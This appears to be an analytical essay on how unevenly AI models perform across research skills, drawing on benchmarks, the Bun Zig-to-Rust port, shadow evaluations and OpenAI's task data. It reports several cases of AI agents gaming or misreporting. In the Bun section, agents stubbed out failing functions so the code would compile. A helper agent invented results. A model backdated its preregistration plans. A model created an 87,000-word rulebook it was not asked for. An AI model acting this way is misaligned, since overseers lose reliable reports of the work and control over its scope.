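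Separate standard scores for each field do not measure breadth. Suppose there are nine fields, and a typical specialist scores 0 in one and −3 in the other eight, relative to each field's experts. The specialist's average is −2.7. A model that matches a typical expert in every field scores 0 in all nine. Each of those scores looks unremarkable, but the model's average is 2.7 standard deviations higher than that of any of the specialists. A list of research skills may therefore need a separate entry for connecting different fields.

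Models had already passed experts on some biology tests by May 2025. That month, in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen compared 27 models on eight tests, running each test ten times. The best models beat the reported expert scores on three of the tests without tools. On the text-only virology questions, o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

Justen also divided the model's lead over experts in accuracy by the gap between expert accuracy and a perfect score. If experts get 21.1% and a model gets twice that, the result is 0.211 / 0.789, or 0.27. "Twice as good as experts" and "about a quarter of the way from experts to full marks" can therefore describe the same result, and neither is a standard score.

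All of these tests cover biology, where worries about weapons give testers a strong reason to recruit experts. Percentiles for machine learning knowledge would be more useful to someone choosing an assistant for AI safety research. Models probably do well there too, since so many of the papers are free online, but the virology figures don't show that they do.

### Tests that models have seen or outgrown

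A model can score well on a public test by remembering the answers if they were in its training text, and this is hard to rule out. The problem is less serious for a test of pure recall, where remembering published text is the skill being measured, than for a test meant to show that a model can troubleshoot a laboratory problem nobody has written up. World-Class Bio reduces the risk because its answers often depend on insights that are unpublished or hard to find by searching. SecureBio also withholds some of its tests from public release.

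Tests also stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the maximum. Justen already saw signs of this in three of his eight tests in 2025. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many tests of AI in biology as pretty much saturated. Harder tests postpone the problem, and SecureBio is about to release a second version of its virology test.

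Seth Donoughe, who until recently directed SecureBio's AI group, says that expert-written tests cannot be made harder indefinitely. Experts write the questions and other experts check the answers, so once a system outperforms the best of them, nobody can supply the correct answers. He proposes setting tasks that people cannot do but can verify, such as finding a new mathematical proof or predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. He warns that this doesn't work for new ideas, judgements and research directions, whose value usually becomes clear only much later.

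The best evidence that AI systems can do better work than experts comes from tests that involve analysing data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a test that the company developed and ran on its own Claude models, in which they investigate real biological datasets. Anthropic found that its then current models were on a par with human experts overall, and that the latest ones solved many problems that a panel of experts could not, sometimes using very different strategies.

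A model that matches the panel overall but solves problems the panel could not has an uneven profile, and the panel's score is a poor upper limit on what the model can do. This result comes from Anthropic, but others can now run the test. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard* (2026), dated 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81% and took about 18 minutes per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 79% and took under five minutes. These figures show that several companies' models do well on the test, but they don't confirm the comparison with people, which depends on Anthropic's panel.

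### Making code run faster

Many claims about superhuman coding speed confuse how fast a system writes code with how fast the code runs. The most quoted figure, 52 times, comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and refers to how fast the code runs.

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. The model's score is the average speed-up over the starting code. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), written by one of Anthropic's co-founders, lists the results so far.

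| Date | Model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold improvement. It concludes that Claude became superhuman at this part of research in under a year.

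A 52-fold speed-up by the model and a 4-fold speed-up by a person do not show that the model is 13 times as good. Anthropic itself warns against relying on the size of the speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison also depends on the unit. If the original program took 100 minutes, the person would cut it to 25 minutes and the model to just under two, so the person would save 75 minutes and the model 98.

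The human figure is also a single data point, and a standard score would need results from many researchers. Showing that the model does better work than the best expert would require knowing how far experts get when they have weeks, but Anthropic gives no human result beyond eight hours. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, finds that most tests of AI research skills have no human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. METR adds that a system may do well on textbook or toy problems without being able to improve code that the leading companies have already optimised heavily. This warning applies to Anthropic's task, because it starts from a small model that trains on an ordinary processor.

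The rise from 2.9 to 52 is still impressive, and it is a fair comparison between models because the task, the checks and presumably the starting code stayed the same for a year. The comparison would be more reliable if an outside organisation had run the test, since a developer that reuses a test for every release may unintentionally train its models towards it.

The result also doesn't transfer to every kind of engineering. Clark reports another test, PostTrainBench, in which a system must improve a small model by training it further. The human reference is the version that the model's developers released, which talented researchers had worked on. As of April 2026, the best systems scored 25% to 28% and the human versions 51%. Anthropic's task gives feedback within moments, since the code either runs faster or doesn't. Clark notes that a related task, writing fast low-level code for AI chips,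 suits AI systems unusually well because the results are easy to verify.

### How much code AI systems write

Anthropic's figures on its programmers measure something closer to writing speed. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

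The 80% figure is the share of lines added to Anthropic's production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, since its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Both figures measure only who wrote the lines. An engineer still sets the goal and reviews the result, and a company could reach 80% with an assistant no faster than its staff.

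Output per person is more informative, and the gain is smaller when the measure is closer to finished work than to lines of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

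On individual tasks the gains can be much larger. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic chose these examples, and the human times are estimates by people who didn't do the work by hand. Anthropic also reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, so the gain they describe is mostly in speed.

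### Porting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a more detailed account of this speed. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, which had led to a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so this too is a developer's account of its own model.

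He started with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. When he scaled this up, about 64 instances worked at once, and at peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. That is about 20 lines a minute per instance, including those reviewing, so most of the superhuman rate comes from running many copies.

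Sumner merged the result into Bun's main codebase 11 days after starting. The work had cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He wrote the first version of Bun, so he is in a good position to judge, but nobody has tested his estimate.

Writing the code took less time than getting it to work. At their peak rate, the agents would write the roughly 780,000 lines of the Rust version in ten hours. None of the first full draft worked, and putting its parts in order revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents were working through these errors by the early hours of 6 May, less than two days after the first commits. Nearly all the remaining time until the merge on 14 May went into getting the program to compile, start and pass its tests.

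Speed also multiplied mistakes. Early on, some instances ran commands that undid the work of others, and Sumner had to stop the process and change its instructions. When the agents were told to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so he added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the process, so the speed depended partly on one experienced engineer's attention.

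The project suited AI unusually well. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in, and the old program defined exactly what the new one should do. This made the port a checkable task, meaning that people can confirm the result with much less effort than it would take to produce it. Few research projects have such a reference to compare against, and without one, human reviewers have to do the checking.

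Even this test suite missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (features that worked before the port and broke after it), all of which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and updated a list. The Rust compiler removed that line from the builds that users run, so the list stopped updating there, although it still worked in the developers' test builds.

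The port's speed depends on when it is considered finished. It took 11 days to reach the merge, against an estimated year, which is about 33 times faster. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, 45 days after the start, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed the change. For Bun's other users, the Rust version was still a preview when he wrote his account in July. Willison (2026), who found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, noted on 19 July that Bun's latest numbered release was still the one from 12 May, two days before the merge. That was 77 days after the start, which makes the port less than five times faster than the estimated year, although engineers porting Bun by hand would presumably have needed time for testing too.

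## Finding the weakest skill: judgement in open-ended research

Claude translated Bun into Rust in 11 days, but Sumner had already decided that the port was worth doing, and the old program defined what a correct result looked like. Researchers usually have to work out for themselves whether a project is worth doing and how to recognise a correct result. The timing of the crossing point depends largely on how well AI systems do this.

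Finding the weakest research skill by testing each one separately is difficult because most available tests cover skills that are easy to score, such as making code run faster. No program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Other skills hardly show up in short tests. Changing course, for example, matters most after days of work on a failing approach, which an hour-long test can't reproduce.

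METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early sign of how much the time limit matters. METR gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering problems, which a program scored automatically. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours in total, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times faster than people, and one wrote faster GPU code than any of the experts, but they gained much less from extra time. The two-hour results alone would have made the agents look like better research engineers than the experts.

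The alternative is to give a system a whole research project and see where it fails. But a failed project doesn't prove that any one skill is weak. If a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. To find a weak skill, someone has to read the project's record and find the step where the system went wrong, or repeat the project with a person taking over one step at a time.

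### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole projects and read the records. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the main question of a paper that was not yet public, had an agent try to answer it, and asked the paper's authors to review the result. The agent could not have learned the answer in training or found it online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

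Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, where reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Acceptance is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper was about the characters and traits a language model can take on and how well people can control them. The TabPFN paper, named after a model that makes predictions from tables of data, looked for a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data such a model can handle. Each paper's authors wrote the question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches.

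The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. Each had five days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credits for graphics processors. Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline to six days when the agents handed in drafts that the agents themselves rated below the standard for acceptance. An agent could search the web, start helper agents, and check its remaining time and money at any moment. It could also have its drafts reviewed by another AI agent and three outside review tools.

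The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

These scores are at the bottom of the scale. A rejection alone would mean little, because top conferences also reject most papers written by people. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

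The engineering went much better than expected. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, and ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. People had to fix one bug in the surrounding software, and they asked for a more readable rewrite at the end. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question before the runs had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

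### Where the two projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues then spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The reviewers found both agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting, and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. Since the agents always began with their most ambitious idea, they ended up with their least interesting one.

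They also made up their minds far too early. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not exist.

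Over fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a person whose paper had failed fifteen reviews would probably have started to doubt the whole approach. The reviewer may also have been less perceptive than it seems, because it buried the serious objections among minor ones and was milder than the human experts. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

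Neither money nor time limited the agents. Both spent less than half their budget for model use, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents are poor at judging how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people. The agents also lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and only one agent used the best outside review tool, although each had a paid credit for it.

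Of the seven research skills, the agents were good at knowing the literature and at coding and running experiments, but poor at designing experiments, reading results, changing course and writing up. Nobody tested how well they choose a question, because Kirgis and colleagues had supplied it. They could not agree on the underlying cause of the weaknesses. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early belief. The logs cannot settle this, but a rerun could help. For example, a person could step in once, when the TabPFN agent gave up on its sixth approach, and tell it to start again with better data. If the agent then wrote a good paper, its main weakness would be knowing when to start again.

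### How much two cases can show

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach because they had already answered the question themselves. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent into writing up a negative result when it should have reported that it had found nothing.

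In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon become a runaway process. To counter their bias, they recruited colleagues who disagree with them and published the reviews and as many of the logs as they could. They are also looking for people with opposing views to join the core team of future evaluations.

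A more basic limitation is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question, budget and six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. The study therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but not that they did worse than a person would have under the same conditions. The agents left some of their budgets unspent, so the time limit is unlikely to explain the result. Without a human baseline, though, the size of the gap in judgement is still unknown.

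Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. The new agent made many of the same mistakes, although it did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different ideas, so it had little left to test its best idea properly. The Claude agents had instead spent too little, so neither model planned the six-day project well.

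### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on tasks its own staff give them. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It matters that the tasks are well defined and that people direct the work, because a large part of what the shadow evaluations left to the agents was defining the task. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

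Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of it. That share could be small even if the agents plan well. The researchers Owen interviewed said that early planning decisions take little time, so planning would be a small share of anyone's output, and OpenAI's researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

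OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, this one subtitled *The jagged frontier*. From March to October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differed widely between kinds of work. Two of the five figures below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the other three come from OpenAI's summary.

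| Task | Agents' success rate on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model for its users. Its place at the bottom is surprising because the agents in the shadow evaluations did all the engineering without trouble. This is probably because an agent running its own experiments can write simple code from scratch, while OpenAI's serving software is large and, like the code METR had warned about, already heavily optimised. So coding, too, includes several different skills.

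The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, highlights the 46%, and the article's summary adds that agents fail three quarters of complex inference coding tasks. But the 25% success rate counts only tasks that agents completed without help, so the other 75% may include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

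The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what they delegate. If researchers get better at picking tasks that suit the agents, the success rate goes up without any improvement in the agents, and it can fall while the agents improve if researchers delegate more ambitious tasks. OpenAI also gives no success rate for experienced engineers, who would not get every attempt at inference code right first time either.

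Most importantly, the table has no row for choosing what to work on. Researchers who rarely delegate a skill produce no data about it, so the weakest skill could be missing from the table. The closest OpenAI came to measuring this skill was asking its staff where the ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Staff working on later training and on safety still credited people with all the main ideas for both models. People may be inclined to overrate their own part, but the change between two models released about two months apart suggests that this human advantage may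 not last, and one researcher told OpenAI he had no confidence that it would.

This weakness may not matter much in an assistant, because the researchers using it would still choose the questions. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

### Choosing questions and designing studies

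*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of empirical political economy, and assessed the choice of question separately from the design of the study. It found that the newest models designed better studies than Snyder's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The numbers, all from blind comparisons, appear in a Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026). Graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and older models stayed weak for nearly two years. From January 2026, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic suddenly did much better, largely by learning to look for natural experiments, in which events happen to have divided people or places into groups that researchers can fairly compare. GPT-6.2 Astra's designs won 93% of the time. On the choice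 of question, no model from before 2026 scored above 50%, which would mean a draw with Snyder, and no OpenAI model has since. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse here than some much cheaper models, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder.

Snyder is a demanding baseline, so a model that loses to him more often than not may still choose questions better than a typical political scientist. He and the journals had also already judged his published questions worth answering, so the models were competing with his best ideas. On study design, the models may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included his papers and later criticism of them. The gap between the two skills is still striking, because GPT-6.2 Astra's designs almost always beat his and its questions usually did not.

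*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers more direct evidence for someone choosing an assistant for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals about which the researchers felt strongly confident, and the task is to say which proposal in each pair they preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Fable 5 got 60%, while the estimate for another human researcher is 77%. That is about 55 pairs against 71, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance even with so few pairs.

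The test counts agreement with people as correct, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The test can therefore show that a model is below human level but not that it is above it. The earlier experiment in which AI systems predicted which idea would do better on benchmarks avoids this problem, but a benchmark score is only one reason to care about an idea, and often a minor one in safety research.

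In *TasteVal*, however, which tests how well models design and interpret experiments, the best model beat the experts. The score measures how little computing power a model needs to match the expert, so a model that needs half as much scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The baseline for each task was the best attempt among those of at least two experts. The leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but progress measured by the quality of the final result has been much steadier, doubling about every 15 months.

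Hall and Myers mention this result as evidence about AI's ability to direct its own research, but the models in *TasteVal* never choose a problem. The result still conflicts with the shadow evaluations, in which agents designed poor experiments and misread the results. Either Opus 5.5 is much better at designing and interpreting experiments than Opus 4.8 was, or the difference comes from the tasks. A model working on a *TasteVal* problem has a score to improve and learns from each experiment whether it is getting closer. The agents in the shadow evaluations had only their own judgement and repeated rejections to go on. A shadow evaluation with Opus 5.5 would help separate the two explanations. Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

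### Not knowing when to stop

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who co-wrote the paper on the "jagged technological frontier", described his tests of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and says the model almost meets this definition. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps are harder to describe now that simple errors and made-up facts no longer account for them.

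One test was to find an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper about it. Claude chose to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, and when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50, they fell by about 17%. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests the extra companies were not of high quality. Mollick thought the question was important and the design clever, and that on a first read the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student.

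The paper is also 182 pages long. Claude had other AI agents criticise it, answered each criticism with a new analysis, and never cut anything. The agents in the shadow evaluations had responded to criticism by adding caveats. Claude and these agents dealt with each objection separately and did not consider what the paper as a whole needed. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project, and nobody, including him, has fully checked the results.

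In another test, Mollick asked Claude to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week website with tests. The second was a children's game in which the user rang bells. Claude fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself. He admits he can't always tell whether such problems come from weak judgement, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted.

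The clearest case of not stopping comes from 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tests. Claude led a team of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds of very uneven quality in two days. Mollick told it to stop making new ones and polish those it had. Some days later, he sent other agents to check on progress, and they found that Claude had set up a bureaucracy to manage the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules.

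These are one user's impressions of a model that Anthropic let him try before release, and he compared it with what he expects of people, not with people doing the same tasks. They still suggest which problems a supervisor should expect from the newest models. The Claude agents in the shadow evaluations gave up too early, and Fable 5.2 went on too long. A researcher who uses either as an assistant has to decide when the work is finished.

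### Why judgement lags behind

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from automating most intellectual work. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which predates the 2026 tests, summarises the resulting report. The first limitation it describes is performance on tasks that are hard to verify, and its explanation starts from the same point about training that Metz made. It adds that many real decisions take a long time to show their effects, and even then it is hard to tell which decision caused which effect. Other decisions rest on intuitive or aesthetic judgement that nobody can score objectively.

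Choosing a research question has all of these features. Someone who picks a bad one may not find out for a year, and may never know whether the question or the execution was at fault. Designing an experiment for a problem with a numerical score has none of them, and neither does the work of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, who also had a score to improve. The explanation fits the results in political economy less well, because models now design studies very well even though nobody can score a design automatically. Perhaps the rules for a sound design are explicit enough that models can learn them from textbooks and referee reports, while few people have written down what makes a question good.

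Most of the experts also thought that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. Agents built to write papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting tangents. Other limitations in the list, such as difficulty staying on track over long tasks and learning on the job, match what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because six of Kirgis's co-authors work at the institute and some of them suggested the method. AISI proposes watching for signs of progress that no program can grade, such as a model winning an essay prize.

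### What can mislead the tester

Bad tools can make a skill look weaker than it is. In the shadow evaluations, a bug in OpenClaw, the open-source software that the Claude agents ran in, crashed the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times. Each crash erased some of the agent's memory of the project. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since the agent that crashed less often made the same mistakes. In earlier trials without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and handed in unreadable papers within a few days. A tester who had stopped there would have wrongly counted knowledge of the literature as one of its weak skills.

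A model's limits can also be deliberate. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted what the model could do in advanced AI research. A low score from such a model would partly reflect the restriction.

Cheating has the opposite effect. An agent that has to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer, and an automatic scorer would record an excellent result. This mostly threatens strong scores on checkable tasks, but it can also hide a weak skill. An agent that reports only the analyses that worked looks better at designing experiments than it is. Seven of 11 survey respondents expected the shadow agents to do this, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of it in the logs or the code. The agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Five times, a helper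 agent invented or misreported results, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. Mollick found a milder problem in the company registration paper. He had asked Claude to preregister the study, which means publicly fixing its hypotheses and methods in advance. Claude kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

The weakest skill also changes from one model to the next. In the political economy test, GPT-4 was poor at designing studies, but study design is now GPT-6.2 Astra's strongest skill. Claude Fable 5.1 chose better questions than Snyder but was somewhat behind OpenAI's models at design, so a laboratory that switched between the two companies' models would have to watch for different mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues could not get GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model they tried, to work properly in the software in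 which Opus 4.8 later ran for six days. A laboratory's profile of a model's skills is therefore out of date as soon as the laboratory changes the model or the tools it works in.

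## Estimating how far ahead the strongest skills will be

Laboratories will probably replace today's models several times before the weakest research skill reaches human level, so current test results can't show directly how far ahead the strongest skills will be by then. Someone has to project the profile forward, which takes four numbers:

- s, how far the strongest skill is above the human baseline today
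- d, how far the weakest research skill is below it
- a, how much the strongest skill improves each year
- b, how much the weakest research skill improves each year

The weakest skill reaches human level, which is the crossing point, after d/b years. In that time the strongest skill gains a × d/b, so its lead over people at the crossing point is

lead = s + a × d/b

Suppose, for illustration, that the strongest skill is 3 standard deviations above the baseline and improves by one a year, and that the weakest is 2 below.

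| The weakest skill improves | Years to the crossing point | Lead of the strongest skill | People at least that good, on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as the strongest | 1 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Equally fast | 2 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Half as fast | 4 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion |

On a bell curve, about one person in 780 billion would be 7 standard deviations above the average. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, and no real skill follows a bell curve that far from the average, so a lead of 7 means little more than "better than everyone".

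Only the ratio of the two rates affects the lead. If a laboratory doubles both, the crossing point comes in half the time and the lead is the same, so whether automated research arrives in 2028 or 2040 has no bearing on how uneven the system will be then. Faster progress on the weakest skill can stop the lead from growing, but it can't bring a system that is already at +3 on recall back to roughly human level.

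The virology results give rough real values for two of the four numbers. Converted from accuracy to standard scores, recall was about +1.55 in April 2025 and +2.1 a year later, so s is about 2.1 and a is about 0.55 a year. Nobody has measured d or b for research judgement, and the safety-proposal test results don't convert into standard deviations. If judgement is 2 standard deviations below the baseline and improves as fast as recall, the lead at the crossing point will be about 4.1. If it improves by only 0.25 a year, the crossing point is eight years away and the lead will be about 6.5.

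The formula holds only if both rates stay constant, a standard deviation means roughly the same thing for both skills, and today's weakest skill is the last to reach human level. The last condition can fail, because a skill at −2 that gains one unit a year reaches human level in two years, while a skill at −1 that gains a quarter of a unit a year takes four. The formula should use the d and b of the research skill with the largest d/b, which a test of current skill levels can't identify.

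### Ten skills at once

Research involves more than two skills, and a longer list of skills tends to include more extreme levels. Suppose a system's levels on ten skills scatter at random around its own average, following a bell curve. The gap between the highest and lowest is then 3.08 standard deviations on average. If every skill improves at the same rate, this gap is also the strongest skill's lead at the crossing point.

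The jaggedness index, which measures this scatter, was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro in the two-test example by Morris and colleagues. Neither number is a fair estimate of the scatter across a model's whole skill profile, but they can serve as examples of wide and narrow scatter.

| Number of skills on the list | Expected lead with a scatter of 1.50 | Expected lead with a scatter of 0.91 |
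|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 4.1 |

Even in the narrow case with only seven skills, the strongest skill would be about as good as that of the best person in 140. These figures are probably too low for the two models, because the index understates the scatter when calculated from only two tests. The usual correction for a small sample raises 1.50 to 2.12, and the expected lead for ten skills from 4.6 to 6.5. On the other hand, real skills overlap, so a list that counts debugging and writing code separately has fewer independent chances of an extreme value than its length suggests.

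One measured profile is about as uneven as the wide case. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports AI models' scores on tasks from a standard adult intelligence test. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st on perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles. On a bell curve, these scores are at least 2.05 standard deviations above the average and at least 2.33 below it, so the gap is at least about 4.4. But this compares the models with the general population, and visual puzzles are not on the list of research skills. The low score also depends on the test, since Gemini 3 Pro beat the human average on a different set of visual puzzles.

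### Why profiles may stay uneven

In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave four reasons to expect AI to stay uneven.

Toner's first reason is that training works best on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Second, some work depends on context that nobody can paste into a model. A model can be given a codebase as text, but the colleague who manages her centre's finances has to know which of the university's guidance documents are out of date and whom to call when a form doesn't work. Third, in some settings, such as military ones, opponents try to make the system fail. Finally, some work is at least partly physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds parts for his experiments, and on her last visit to his laboratory she found a takeout container taped to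 the equipment.

The last two reasons hardly apply to AI research, which people do on computers, and Toner uses a scientific team as her example of a setting where nobody wants the AI to fail. The skills that AI research needs may therefore even out sooner than those the whole economy needs. The first two reasons do apply, and both affect research judgement.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, tried to prove that training tends to produce uneven skills. Training makes many small adjustments to a model, each reducing its error on some objective. In their theory, a skill improves only as far as these adjustments happen to help it. The total amount of adjustment is finite, so improving one skill more leaves less adjustment for the others, unless the skills share some internal machinery.

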